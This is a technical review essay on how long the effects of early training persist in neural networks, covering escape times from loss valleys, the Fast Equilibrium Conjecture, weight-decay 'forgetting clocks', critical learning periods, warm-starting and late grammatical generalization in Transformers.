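Their test case was a table with two rows and two columns:

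$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & ? \\ 0.25 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Filling the gap with 4 makes the second column four times the first, so the table has rank 1. A rank-2 solution fits the three known entries equally well but puts a small number in the gap. Wang and Jacot trained a network with large λ and η, and at various points branched off copies that continued with small values of both. The main run jumped to rank 1 at around step 2,000. Copies made before the jump filled the gap wrongly, while those made after it filled the gap correctly, so switching to small λ and η did not undo the jump.

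The guaranteed minimum chance of a jump for this table is about one half raised to the power 1/(ηλ), ignoring logarithmic factors. With η = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, that is around one in 10¹⁵ for each stretch of 50 steps. With the gentle settings, η = 0.02 and λ = 0.001, it is one in 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ for each stretch of 50,000. Jumps are far more common in practice, as the one at step 2,000 shows, but Wang and Jacot warn that the average wait can still be "absurdly large". In a harder version of the table, all five networks with four layers jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five with three layers jumped during training.

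With unlimited training, every run would eventually reach rank 1 or 0, even if the true table has a higher rank. Wang and Jacot therefore recommend training long enough to remove the surplus features but not the real ones. If two runs begin at different ranks, more training can make them agree by erasing something that one of them had learned correctly.

The proof requires each draw to be independent of the last. In practice, training usually shuffles the dataset and uses every example once per epoch, so the lucky stretch would have to fit within a single epoch, which may be impossible.

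This theorem is hard to reconcile with the upward jumps that Ersoy and Wiesner observed, though their λ of 0.32 may be too large for it to apply. The two studies also treat noise differently. Ersoy and Wiesner model it as constant random motion, like heat, which can carry a network over any barrier in either direction. Wang and Jacot analyze the actual random draws and conclude that the comparison with heat is misleading because it assigns a positive probability to jumps that cannot happen.

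### Noise that fades as the fit improves

Unlike the temperature of a room, training noise depends on where the network is. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, show that with squared error the variance of the noise is roughly proportional to the loss itself. Examples that the network already fits well produce small gradients, and small gradients differ little from batch to batch. The expected wait then depends on the ratio of the loss at the top of the pass to the loss at the bottom of the valley:

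$$\tau \propto \left(\frac{L_{\text{top}}}{L_{\text{bottom}}}\right)^{\frac{B}{\eta h}+1-\frac{n}{2}}$$

Here *h* is the curvature of the loss at the minimum along the escape route, and *n* is the number of directions in which the loss curves appreciably.

The wait grows exponentially with *B*/η, even though the formula is a power law, because *B*/η is in the exponent. Mori and colleagues tested the formula on a small network trained to tell even digits from odd ones, using batches of 10, and found that *h* = 95.6 and *n* = 9 fitted well. With those values, if the loss at the top is twice the loss at the bottom, the ratio term is about 125 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 175,000 at 0.005. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) describe the result as replacing the exponential dependence on the learning rate with a power law, but the formula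 does not support that description. The test was indirect, since Mori and colleagues timed how long the loss took to exceed a chosen threshold, not how long the network took to enter another valley.

Under this formula, well-fitted solutions are much harder to leave. With an exponent of 7 and a barrier that rises 0.1 above the valley floor, a loss of 0.1 at the bottom gives a ratio of 2 and a term of 128. A loss of 0.001 gives a ratio of 101 and a term of about 10¹⁴. At exactly zero loss the wait is infinite, but weight decay keeps the network slightly away from a perfect fit, so some noise remains.

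Some researchers think that batch noise includes occasional very large pushes. If so, a network could jump out of a valley, and the escape time would depend mainly on the valley's width rather than the barrier's height. Huang and Deng describe this as an open debate. Xie and colleagues compared gradients across batches and found that the noise was close to a normal distribution for batches of more than 16 examples, which is evidence against frequent jumps.

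Lowering the learning rate late in a run makes escape much less likely, whatever form the noise takes. Under the Arrhenius law, a tenfold cut lengthens a wait of 22,000 steps to more than 10⁴³. Huang and Deng compare this to a cooling liquid freezing into glass. If a network has not crossed a barrier by the time the learning rate falls, it will almost certainly not cross it before training ends.

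### Ways around a barrier

Two networks with a barrier on the straight line between them may still be connected by another route. Huang and Deng review evidence that separately trained networks are often connected by curved paths along which the loss stays low. They also cite a proof by Nguyen that, in sufficiently large networks of a common type, all the best solutions form one connected set. The straight-line barriers that Lin and Wang measured between grokked networks may therefore overstate how isolated those networks were.

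The copying task of Arditi and colleagues shows how extra neurons can open a path. With a single hidden neuron, the perfect solutions satisfy *ab* = 1 and form two branches that never meet. With two hidden neurons the output is (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂)*x*, and the weights can follow

$$a_1=b_1=\cos\theta,\qquad a_2=b_2=\sin\theta$$

Since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, the model copies its input perfectly at every angle. As θ goes from 0 to 180 degrees, *a*₁ and *b*₁ both change from 1 to −1 without raising the loss.

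But nothing pushes the model along this path. The sum of the squared weights is 2 everywhere on it, so ordinary weight decay doesn't move the model along it, and random errors in the labels push the weights at right angles to it. Xie and colleagues likewise argue that noise produces almost no movement along a completely flat path. A low-loss path removes the exponentially long wait to cross a barrier, but a network will follow the path only if some regularizer pushes it toward the far end, and then only as slowly as it would drift within a valley.

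Training can also stall where there is no barrier. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) study tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs by multiplication in a branching structure. They prove that if such a network can represent the target, every imperfect solution has a path to lower loss that never goes uphill. Yet gradient descent cannot efficiently learn some of these targets, such as parity, where the network has to tell whether the number of ones among certain inputs is odd.

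The obstacle is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in some direction. For parity with *n* inputs, Furman and colleagues find a saddle around the half-learned solution where the loss falls no faster than about the (*n*/2)th power of the distance from the saddle. With 20 inputs, moving a tenth of a unit away lowers the loss by roughly 10⁻¹⁰. The gradient there is so small that a network could appear to have finished training even though its loss could still decrease.

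Researchers disagree about whether grokking involves a barrier. According to Ersoy and Wiesner, Rubin and colleagues compared it to a phase transition with an entropy barrier, which arises when very few weight settings lie on the way between two states, even if their loss is not high. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found no entropy barrier and proposed that grokking resembles the relaxation of glass, which approaches equilibrium gradually, without a single decisive escape. If they are right, the Arrhenius law does not correctly predict how long grokking takes. But their finding is about grokking, so it does not rule out barriers between two solutions that both generalize.

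### The Fast Equilibrium Conjecture

The strongest evidence that training erases its early history fairly quickly comes from networks with normalization layers, which rescale the signals between layers. In *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, Li, Lyu and Arora (2020) proposed that the outputs of such networks stop depending on the starting point after on the order of 1/λₑ steps. Here λₑ, the effective weight decay, is the learning rate η times the weight decay λ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 1/λₑ is 20,000 steps. Earlier theory allowed this time to grow exponentially with 1/η.

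Stated more exactly, the Fast Equilibrium Conjecture concerns two groups of runs whose starting weights, *w*₀ and *w*′₀, come from different distributions. Both groups train with the same constant η and λ. For any input *x* from a suitable range, there should be a time *T* of order 1/λₑ such that

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(P_{f(w_t,\,x)},\;P_{f(w'_t,\,x)}\big)\approx 0\quad\text{for all } t\ge T$$

where *P* is the distribution of the network's output across the runs in a group. The distance *d* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. A stronger version says that the two groups also remain alike if both then go through the same further training.

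A rough calculation shows where the time scale comes from. Because of the normalization, multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged, so only their direction matters. The gradient is at right angles to the weights, and it shrinks as they grow. Let *G* be the squared length of the weights and σ the typical size of the noisy gradient when *G* = 1. Each step adds about η²σ²/*G* to *G*, while weight decay removes about 2ηλ*G*. The two balance when

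$$G=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}$$

and each step then turns the weights by an angle of about √(2ηλ). With the settings above, that is 0.01 radians, or about half a degree. If the turns were random and independent, they would add up to about 1.4 radians after 20,000 steps, which is close to a right angle. The loss restricts where the weights can turn, so this makes the time scale plausible without proving that the start no longer matters.

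The weights keep changing direction indefinitely at this constant length, so *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) distinguishes between the length settling and the weights themselves settling. The balance also takes time to form, and *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) cites evidence that a sudden change in the learning rate or a very small learning rate can upset it.

Li and colleagues tested the conjecture on handwritten digits with three training schedules and 500 runs of each. One schedule was constant. Another started with four times the learning rate, and the third with four times the weight decay. Both were lowered in two stages, so all three schedules had the same λₑ from epoch 81. From about then on, the three groups of runs had almost identical average training and test errors, and they remained alike after further training with a lower learning rate and no weight decay. For individual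 test images, the measured difference between the groups' predictions kept shrinking as the researchers included more runs, as it should if the true difference is close to zero.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger network that sorted color photographs into ten classes. Five runs followed different random schedules for 500 epochs and then switched to the same settings. Their accuracy and weight length converged, and after a final cut in the learning rate all five reached about 95 percent test accuracy. In another experiment, Li and colleagues took networks that had reached equilibrium and disturbed them by dividing η by 10 and multiplying λ by 10, which leaves λₑ unchanged. The recovery time was nearly proportional to 1/λₑ.

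The weights still depended on each run's history. Averaging the weights of two networks from the same run improved test accuracy by about 2 percentage points, even when the networks were thousands of epochs apart. Averaging networks from different random starts gives no such benefit. Each run apparently stayed in its own region of weight space while its outputs became more like those of the other runs.

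### What the proofs leave open

Three later papers prove versions of the conjecture, which could fail where their assumptions don't hold. *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay* (Li, Wang and Yu, 2022) assumes that the best solutions form one connected set and that the noise acts in every direction. Under these assumptions, every run that starts near this set approaches the same equilibrium. *Three-stage Evolution and Fast Equilibrium for SGD with Non-degerate Critical Points* (Wang and Wang, 2022) describes training as descent into a valley, then diffusion within it, then tunneling to other valleys. Within a practical training time, a run reaches only a temporary equilibrium. The proof treats the noise as standard Gaussian, and Wang and Wang acknowledge that their assumptions do not represent typical neural network training.

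*Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2024) drops several of these restrictions, including the requirement that the valleys form a single basin. It proves that a run will almost certainly stay in its starting basin for an exponentially long time. Fast equilibrium is therefore compatible with the Arrhenius law. Within a basin, the starting point stops mattering after about 1/λₑ steps, but the effect of starting in that basin can last far longer than any practical run.

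The outputs can become fully independent of the start only if the different basins contain much the same mix of functions. Basins that differ only in the order of their neurons meet this condition, which may be why Li, Lyu and Arora found matching outputs in networks whose weights stayed apart, but basins that correspond to different rules need not meet it. The experiments compared predictions on ordinary test images, so they reveal little about off-distribution behavior, where different rules would be easiest to see. The 2020 paper also notes that the conjecture fails for some unusual starts, such as a network in which every neuron is inactive.

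The learning rate must also stay constant long enough for training to reach equilibrium. A tenfold cut makes 1/λₑ ten times as long, and most runs stop soon after the last cut. Li, Lyu and Arora conclude that the finished network's accuracy depends mainly on λₑ in the second-to-last phase, the last one long enough to reach equilibrium.

Even at complete equilibrium, training produces a distribution over networks. Suppose that 70 percent of runs at equilibrium classify an ambiguous digit as a 9 and 30 percent classify it as a 4, regardless of their early training. Two independent runs will then disagree about the digit 42 percent of the time. Disagreement between two finished networks therefore does not show that an early difference has survived. A test has to compare many runs with each training history. The digit experiment used 500 runs per schedule, which was still too few to bring the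 measured difference in predictions down to zero.

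## How long early differences last in experiments

The direct way to measure a forgetting time is to introduce a known difference at the start of training and look for it at the end. Das and colleagues did this by training 6,250 nine-layer networks to sort small color photographs into ten classes. They varied the overall size of the random starting weights across 25 values, from a tenth of a standard size to two and a half times that size. They combined each value with five training methods and five batch sizes, and ran every combination from ten random starts.

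### The size of the starting weights

Plain SGD preserved the effect of the weights' starting size. With batches of 128 images, no weight decay and a learning rate that began at 0.001, the networks fitted at least 99.5 percent of the training images at every starting size, but their average test accuracy was 85.0 percent with the smallest starting weights, 67.5 percent at the standard size and 58.6 percent with the largest. The final size of the weights also depended on their starting size.

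More training of the same kind hardly reduced the differences. In a control with a constant learning rate of 0.001 and one run for each of five starting weight sizes, runs of 5,000 epochs still had a spread of about 26 points. This control is weaker evidence than it seems, because Das and colleagues score each run at the epoch with the lowest loss on a separate validation set. In the 300-epoch runs with the largest starting weights, that epoch came at around 60. If it came equally early in the long runs, thousands of later epochs did not affect the score. The 300-epoch runs do support the claim over that shorter span, because validation accuracy at their last epoch was still 85.6 percent for the smallest starting weights and 61.2 percent for the largest.

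Other training methods removed most of the difference. Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, cut the spread from 26.5 points to 4.3 with the same data, starting learning rate and number of epochs. AdamW left a spread of 4.7 points, and Muon, which keeps the size of each update to a weight matrix roughly fixed, left 4.0. Adam had no weight decay in these runs, so weight decay can't explain its result.

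SGD also erased the difference when Das and colleagues used a standard tuned recipe, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), weight decay of 0.0005 and randomly altered copies of the images. After 200 epochs at batch size 128, the networks that started with the smallest and the largest weights both reached 94.2 percent accuracy, the best in the study.

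### Three forgetting clocks

Das and colleagues explain these results with three running totals, or clocks, that measure how much forgetting a run has had time for. All three come from a model with two weights, *a* and *b*, whose output depends only on their product, as in the copying task of Arditi and colleagues. Let *g* be the derivative of the loss with respect to *ab*. One step of gradient descent with weight decay is then

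$$a \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,a-\eta g b,\qquad b \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,b-\eta g a$$

Squaring both new weights produces the same cross term, −2(1 − ηλ)η*gab*, in each. It cancels when one square is subtracted from the other, so the imbalance *D* = *a*² − *b*² changes by a simple factor:

$$D \leftarrow \left[(1-\eta\lambda)^2-\eta^2g^2\right]D$$

Without weight decay and with infinitely small steps, the factor is 1 and the imbalance never changes. A run that starts at *a* = 1 and *b* = 6 has an imbalance of 1² − 6² = −35. If training brings the product *ab* to 1, the squared weights end up summing to about 35, although weights whose squares sum to 2 would fit equally well.

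Over many small steps, the factors multiply to approximately

$$D_{\text{end}}\approx D_{\text{start}}\;\exp\!\Big(-2\lambda\sum_k\eta_k-\sum_k\eta_k^2g_k^2\Big)$$

where *k* counts the steps. The first sum gives the decay clock, λ∑η. The second gives the noise clock. Near a good fit, *g* is mostly batch noise, with a variance proportional to 1/*B*, so the forgetting it causes builds up as (1/*B*)∑η².

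The third clock applies to adaptive methods such as Adam, which multiply the steps for *a* and *b* by separate factors α and β. The cross terms then no longer cancel, and each step changes the imbalance by

$$-2\eta\,g\,ab\,(\alpha-\beta)$$

plus a smaller term in η². The change is proportional to η itself, so the clock is ∑η. At a learning rate of 0.001, a term in η is a thousand times as large as a term in η², which is why Adam can forget quickly at a rate where plain SGD barely forgets at all.

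The adaptive clock measures how fast the imbalance can move, but the formula does not guarantee that it moves toward zero. When Das and colleagues ran Adam on the two-weight model with the full dataset at every step, the imbalance went from −35 to about −27 and stopped, because the gradient vanished once the model fit the data. With varying batches, the gradients stayed nonzero and the imbalance shrank to about zero.

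A larger caveat is that Das and colleagues offer the three clocks as a way to organize their results and don't prove that the clocks hold for image classifiers. In the two-weight model, the imbalance doesn't affect the output, whereas the starting size changed the classifiers' test accuracy by 26 points.

### Checking the clocks against the data

The decay clock nevertheless predicts well when the difference disappears. These are the results for plain SGD with batches of 128 over 300 epochs, about 94,000 steps:

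| Learning rate at the start | Weight decay λ | Decay clock | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 26.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 23.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.47 | 21.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 18.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.94 | 17.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 9.4 | 0.3 |

The two rows with a clock of 0.94 are the most informative because their spreads are nearly equal, even though one has ten times the learning rate and a tenth of the weight decay of the other. This is the expected result if only the product of learning rate and weight decay matters. Most of the intermediate rows come from a single random start, but the drop from 17.4 points to 0.9 is far larger than the variation between starts elsewhere in the study, which was usually below one point.

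The learning rate fell along a cosine curve to 1 percent of its starting value, but the clock values in the table treat it as constant, so the true values are about half those in the table. After this correction, a listed clock of 0.94 means that weight decay shrinks an unopposed weight to 62 percent of its size. Starting weights of 2.5 times the standard size would shrink to about 1.6 times, which is still large enough to hurt performance. At the same learning rate without weight decay, networks that started at 1.8 times the standard size reached 67.8 percent, and those that started at the standard size reached 75.6 percent. The network with weight decay that started at 2.5 times the standard size reached 71.1 percent, which is between those two results, as this rough calculation predicts. A listed clock of 4.7 would shrink weights from 2.5 times the standard size to about 0.2 times, which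 leaves little of the handicap.

The noise clock explains why 5,000 epochs of plain SGD changed so little. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128, they bring the clock to only 0.012. A run with a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 16 reached 4.7 in 300 epochs, and its spread was 9.7 points. Reaching 4.7 at the slower settings would take about 600 million steps, or 1.9 million epochs. That estimate is probably too low, because the noise fades as the network fits its examples more closely. The 5,000-epoch control therefore covered less than a three-hundredth of the training needed to reach 4.7, so it is weak evidence that the difference is permanent.

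Das and colleagues also tracked how strongly validation accuracy depended on the starting size throughout training. This dependence stayed nearly flat under plain SGD but fell by a factor of 10 to 100 under Adam, AdamW and Muon. When the researchers plotted it against the matching clock instead of epochs, the curves for different batch sizes roughly coincided across a sixteenfold range. The three clocks have different units, so their values can't be compared directly. For example, Adam at batch size 128 had a clock value of about 94 and still showed a spread of 4.3 points.

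The starting size of the weights probably matters so much here because normalization layers make the gradient shrink as the weights grow. If the weights are 25 times larger, the gradient is 25 times smaller, and a step of any given size turns the weights through an angle 25 times smaller, so each training step turns them only about 1/625 as far. In effect, the networks with the largest starting weights began training at a tiny learning rate. Anything that brings the weights down to a common size removes this slowdown, which fits the Fast Equilibrium Conjecture's prediction that weight decay and the learning rate together set the time scale.

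### An early difference that changed sign

A much larger network also kept a trace of its early training in the size of its weights. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) trained language models on web text with Muon and turned weight decay on for only part of the run. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

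A model with 1.4 billion weights was trained with weight decay for the first 44 percent of 28,000 steps. At that point its loss was 0.26 nats higher than that of a control without weight decay, so its typical probability for the correct token was about 23 percent lower. Weight decay was then switched off, and both runs followed the same training rule on the same data from then on. The model that had used weight decay caught up at 73 percent of training and finished with a loss 0.028 nats lower than the control's.

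The two losses were equal at the crossing point, but the early difference still had an effect, which was growing in the opposite direction. Someone who compared only the losses at that point would have mistaken it for the time of forgetting. Equal loss is good evidence of forgetting only if the difference stays near zero on more than one measure.

The treated run can overtake the untreated one very late in training. In a model with 3.4 billion weights, again with decay on for the first 44 percent of training, the treated run moved ahead for good only at 94 percent, after the learning rate had begun its final descent to zero. It finished just 0.005 nats better. When Arefin and colleagues instead gave this model the same number of decay steps as the smaller one, 12,320, it moved ahead for good at 38 percent and finished 0.019 nats better.

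Timing also determined whether weight decay helped. In models with 162 million, 405 million and 1.4 billion weights, applying it during the first tenth of training improved the final loss. Applying it at the same strength and for the same length of time, but starting 60 percent of the way through training, made the final loss worse. Both periods shrank the weights by the same factor, so the total amount of decay cannot explain the difference.

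There is little sign that the benefit of early weight decay disappears in longer runs. In a model with 162 million weights trained for 3,200 steps, weight decay during the first tenth of training improved the loss by 0.015 nats. In a run of 64,000 steps, the improvement was 0.034 nats. But the decay period was also twenty times as long and the decay coefficient was lower, so the comparison doesn't show how long the effect of one fixed early change would last.

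### How the smaller weights kept their effect

Early weight decay left the 1.4-billion-weight model with much smaller weights. When the decay was removed, the norms of the model's weight matrices were 12 to 16 percent of those in the control, and at the end of training they were still only 60 to 66 percent. Muon's updates have a roughly fixed size, so the same update changes a matrix with a smaller norm proportionally more. The treated model's updates therefore stayed larger relative to its weights long after the decay had stopped.

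This difference fades slowly because both networks' weights keep growing. If *W* is a weight matrix and Δ*W* the change in one step, then

$$\lVert W+\Delta W\rVert^2=\lVert W\rVert^2+2\langle W,\Delta W\rangle+\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2$$

where the angle brackets measure how far the step points along the existing weights. In the 162-million-weight models, the two added terms were similar in the treated run and the control. Each step therefore added about the same amount to both squared norms, and the gap between them stayed roughly fixed while the totals rose.

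Suppose the squared weight norms are 400 in the control and 140 in the treated run. Relative step size is inversely proportional to the norm, so it is √(400/140), or about 1.7, times as large in the treated run. After both squared norms have grown by 1,200, the ratio is √(1,600/1,340), or about 1.09. Arefin and colleagues measured a similar decline, from between 1.6 and 1.8 at step 400 to about 1.1 at step 2,800. If the squared norms grow steadily, the remaining difference in relative step size shrinks only in inverse proportion to training time. Weight decay would shrink the difference exponentially, but it was off in these runs.

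At 1.4 billion weights, the gap in squared norm grew between steps 14,000 and 25,200 instead of staying fixed. The increase was 17 to 39 percent, depending on the type of matrix. The control's squared norms roughly doubled over the same steps, so the gap still shrank relative to them.

Arefin and colleagues tested whether the relative step sizes themselves mattered by replaying them in new networks. They recorded the sizes in two runs with 162 million weights, one with early decay and one without. They then trained new networks with constant norms, using the recorded relative step sizes. Across three random starts, the sizes from the early-decay run gave a final loss 0.022 to 0.023 nats lower than those from the control. The original runs had differed by 0.017 nats.

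Swapping the recordings at the end of the decay period showed that most of the 0.022-nat gain came from the steps taken afterward. A network that took the control steps during the period and the early-decay steps afterward gained 0.018 nats. One that took the early-decay steps only during the period and then continued with ordinary Muon gained only 0.0003 nats.

Arefin and colleagues also edited the norms directly. At the end of the decay period, they rescaled the control's weight matrices to the norms of the treated run, without changing their directions, and continued training. In the model with 162 million weights, this gave the control 96 percent of the benefit, and the reverse operation removed 97 percent of it from the treated run. In the model with 405 million weights, the figures were 91 and 71 percent. Nearly all of the effect on the loss was therefore stored in the matrix norms,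 but the 71 percent figure suggests that some of it was stored elsewhere in the larger model.

None of this explains why larger relative steps helped these models, and they did not always help. When weaker decay continued after the early period, it kept the steps even larger, but the final improvement fell from 0.017 nats to 0.007. Early decay also made the loss worse for a 405-million-weight model trained with AdamW, although that run also differed from the Muon runs in its learning rate and other settings.

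The evidence is strongest for the smaller models, because the experiments with 1.4 and 3.4 billion weights used only one random start each. The improvement was between 0.025 and 0.026 nats in all three matched pairs of runs at 405 million weights, and it averaged 0.017 nats over five pairs at 162 million.

### Blurred images and late weight decay

Researchers had found lasting effects of early training long before these studies. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, were inspired by animals, in which a temporary loss of clear vision early in life can permanently damage eyesight. For the first part of training, they blurred a classifier's images by shrinking them from 32 to 8 pixels across and enlarging them again. They then trained it on clear images for 160 more epochs.

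If the training images stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended with up to three times the usual error. A 40-epoch period of blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, and little or none when it began much later. Achille and colleagues concluded that no amount of further training could repair the damage, but 160 epochs of training give only a lower bound on the forgetting time. The falling learning rate in the main experiment does not fully explain these results, since a constant rate produced a similar pattern over a longer time scale.

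Other early changes, such as turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels, left no lasting damage, and Achille and colleagues found that the networks recovered quickly after the correction. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them, even though it was a more drastic change. They suggest that a network trained on blurred images learns that fine detail doesn't exist, while one trained on noise learns nothing about images. Measurements of how strongly the output depended on each layer were consistent with this. After a long period of blur, the network relied mostly on its top layer and no longer went back to relying on the layers that could pick out detail.

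Critical periods can occur in networks much simpler than image classifiers. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reproduced much of the behavior in networks that only multiply by matrices, which are simple enough to analyze mathematically. Training these networks on one task first could also impair later learning of another, depending on how the tasks were related and how long the first stage lasted.

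Golatkar and colleagues treated missing weight decay as another kind of early deprivation. Starting it late raised the test error from 5 to 7 percent. They also tried applying weight decay for only 50 epochs, at different points in the run. An early period gave almost the same accuracy as weight decay throughout, while later periods helped much less. Randomly altering the training images for 50 epochs helped about equally at any point, so the early absence of altered images was easier to make up for than the early absence of weight decay.

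The forgetting clocks may explain why late weight decay failed. Because the learning rate fell during training, the first 50 of the 200 epochs accounted for 95 percent of the noise clock. If the batches held 128 images and λ was 0.0005, both common choices for this task, the decay clock would be about 6.5 for the full run but only 1.4 from epoch 50 onward. These figures account for momentum, which here multiplies the effective learning rate by ten. In the classifiers of Das and colleagues, a clock of 0.94 left most of the early difference in place and 4.7 removed it. The two experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but too little of the clock may have been left after epoch 50 for weight decay to work.

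### Training on part of the data first

Early differences also arise when developers continue training an existing network on new data instead of starting again. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an 18-layer classifier to convergence on half of a photograph collection and then on all of it, and compared it with a network trained on the full collection from the start. Both fitted the training images perfectly, but with SGD the network that began on half the collection reached 51.7 percent accuracy on held-out images, while the other reached 56.2 percent. With Adam, the accuracies were 74.4 and 78.0 percent.

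Even a few epochs on half the data caused harm. L2 penalties on the weights improved both kinds of network but did not close the gap between them. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, was hardly affected. This fits the theory, because it has a single best solution that training approaches from any starting point.

Ash and Adams then tried other learning rates and batch sizes. Some of the warm-started networks caught up with those trained from scratch, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with the weights from the first stage. In catching up, these networks lost what the first stage had contributed, including the head start that was the reason for reusing them. The original gap appeared at a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128. Das and colleagues used the same values in the experiments where plain SGD preserved the effect of starting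 size.

Ash and Adams got better results by multiplying all the weights by a number below 1 and adding a little random noise before each new stage. In simple ReLU networks without bias terms, shrinking every weight by the same factor leaves the predicted classes unchanged, so this "shrink and perturb" step can keep much of what the network has learned. It closed the gap in several settings, and the networks still learned faster than ones trained from scratch. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) later examined the same step as a way to improve training on a fixed dataset.

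The experiment that trained networks longest, relative to how much training they needed, used language models. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) compared models trained only on Python code with models trained first on ordinary text. Training on text first helped greatly when code was scarce. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, it helped as much as adding about a thousand times that much code.

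Pre-training on text hurt the smallest models once code was plentiful. A model with 1 million weights did better when trained from scratch if it had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Hernandez and colleagues called this "ossification", because the first stage seemed to have hardened the weights. To judge how much training could undo it, they estimated how much code a model of a given size needs to get within 1 percent of the loss it would reach with unlimited code. Their small pre-trained models failed to catch up with those trained from scratch even with 10 or 100 times that amount.

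Different training settings might still remove the effect. Hernandez and colleagues used settings chosen for models that start from scratch, did not look for settings that would let the ossified models recover, and warned that large models might behave differently. Later evidence is mixed. *Uncovering Neural Scaling Laws in Molecular Representation Learning* (2023) found a similar reversal in networks that predict the properties of molecules. On one dataset, pre-trained networks did worse than networks trained from scratch once they had more than about 40,000 examples. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) found that more pre-training smoothly lowered the loss of language models on every dataset it tested except the house cat genome. These findings are compatible because pre-training can help on most tasks but still hurt a small model that has abundant data for the new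 task.

### Losing one early difference and keeping another

A training recipe can greatly reduce one early difference and preserve another. Das and colleagues found that Adam cut the effect of starting size about sixfold. Ash and Adams found that replacing SGD with Adam only reduced the penalty for starting on half the data from 4.5 points to 3.6. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, the same change increased the penalty from 2.7 points to 6.4. The two studies used different networks, but if Adam erased early differences in general, both effects should have shrunk.

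Early differences in the size of the weights are unusually easy to erase, because weight decay acts directly on size. Weight decay can bring the weights of two runs to the same size while each run stays in the region of the equal-loss set that it happened to enter early in training.

To measure how easily runs enter different regions, Kwok and colleagues trained a classifier up to a chosen point, copied it, changed one copy slightly and then trained both on the same batches. Changing a single weight at the very start was enough to separate the two runs, but the same change had much less effect 0.5 percent of the way through training. Halfway through training, only changes about 10 percent as large as the starting weights still produced a barrier.

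Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other did not lower the barriers. A better matching method might have lowered them, but the networks' internal responses to the same images also differed, which suggests that they had learned somewhat different functions. Adam and weight decay, which helped erase the effect of starting size, made the networks more likely to separate after a small early change. They can make runs more alike in the size of their weights while making it harder to predict which solution each run will reach.

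Das and colleagues' measure could not detect a separation of this kind. They compare test accuracy averaged over the random starts for each size of starting weights, which hides differences between individual runs. Under the tuned recipe, the smallest and the largest starting weights both led to 94.2 percent accuracy. Each network still misclassified about 5.8 percent of the test images, so two networks that misclassified entirely different images would disagree on about 11.6 percent of the test set.

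## What changes late in language-model training

The sentences used to train a language model can fit both a rule about word order and a rule about grammar, so researchers can check whether the model switches from one rule to the other after its loss stops falling.

### From word order to grammar

In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained small Transformers to turn statements into questions. One rule for doing this is to move the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "does") to the front, and another is to move the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules work for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the second produces the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The training questions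 included only sentences for which both rules give the same result, so the other sentences test off-distribution behavior.

Murty and colleagues trained ten networks at each of five depths for 300,000 steps. The training loss was flat by about step 10,000, before the networks had finished their first pass through the 100,000 training examples in batches of 8. At the best depth, average accuracy on the sentences that separate the rules rose from below 40 percent, when accuracy on familiar sentences stopped improving, to just below 90 percent at the end of training. In a second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, it rose from below 50 percent to just below 80. Earlier researchers had concluded that Transformers fail these tests, partly because the researchers stopped training at the first plateau.

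Murty and colleagues call this late change structural grokking. Unlike in grokking on small arithmetic tasks, the networks already did well on new sentences of the familiar kind, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the change. The size of the weights doesn't explain it. The weights grew throughout training at every depth, whereas in the weight-norm account of grokking, the delay before generalization ends as the weights shrink.

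Even with more training, networks with very few or very many layers rarely or never switched to the grammatical rule, although they reached about the same training loss as the rest. A tree-shaped calculation best approximated the internal computations of the networks that switched most reliably.

### Runs that never settle

The switch depends heavily on the training data. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, repeated the question task with 50 random seeds, which determine a run's starting weights and the order of its data. The original dataset also contains statements that the network only has to copy. Some of these have a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table". To predict the verb, a network has to keep track of the subject across the clause. In the other statements, extra clauses come at the end, and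 a network can predict the verb well enough from the nearest noun.

When Qin and colleagues removed the copying examples, no network got more than 75 percent of the separating questions right. When they kept only copying examples with a clause in the middle, networks strongly preferred the grammatical rule. When 99 percent of the copying examples were of the simpler kind, networks consistently used word order and scored 0 percent on the separating questions. All of these networks answered the familiar questions perfectly. The preference for the grammatical rule therefore came largely from the copying examples, and a regularizer acting on the questions alone might never have produced it.

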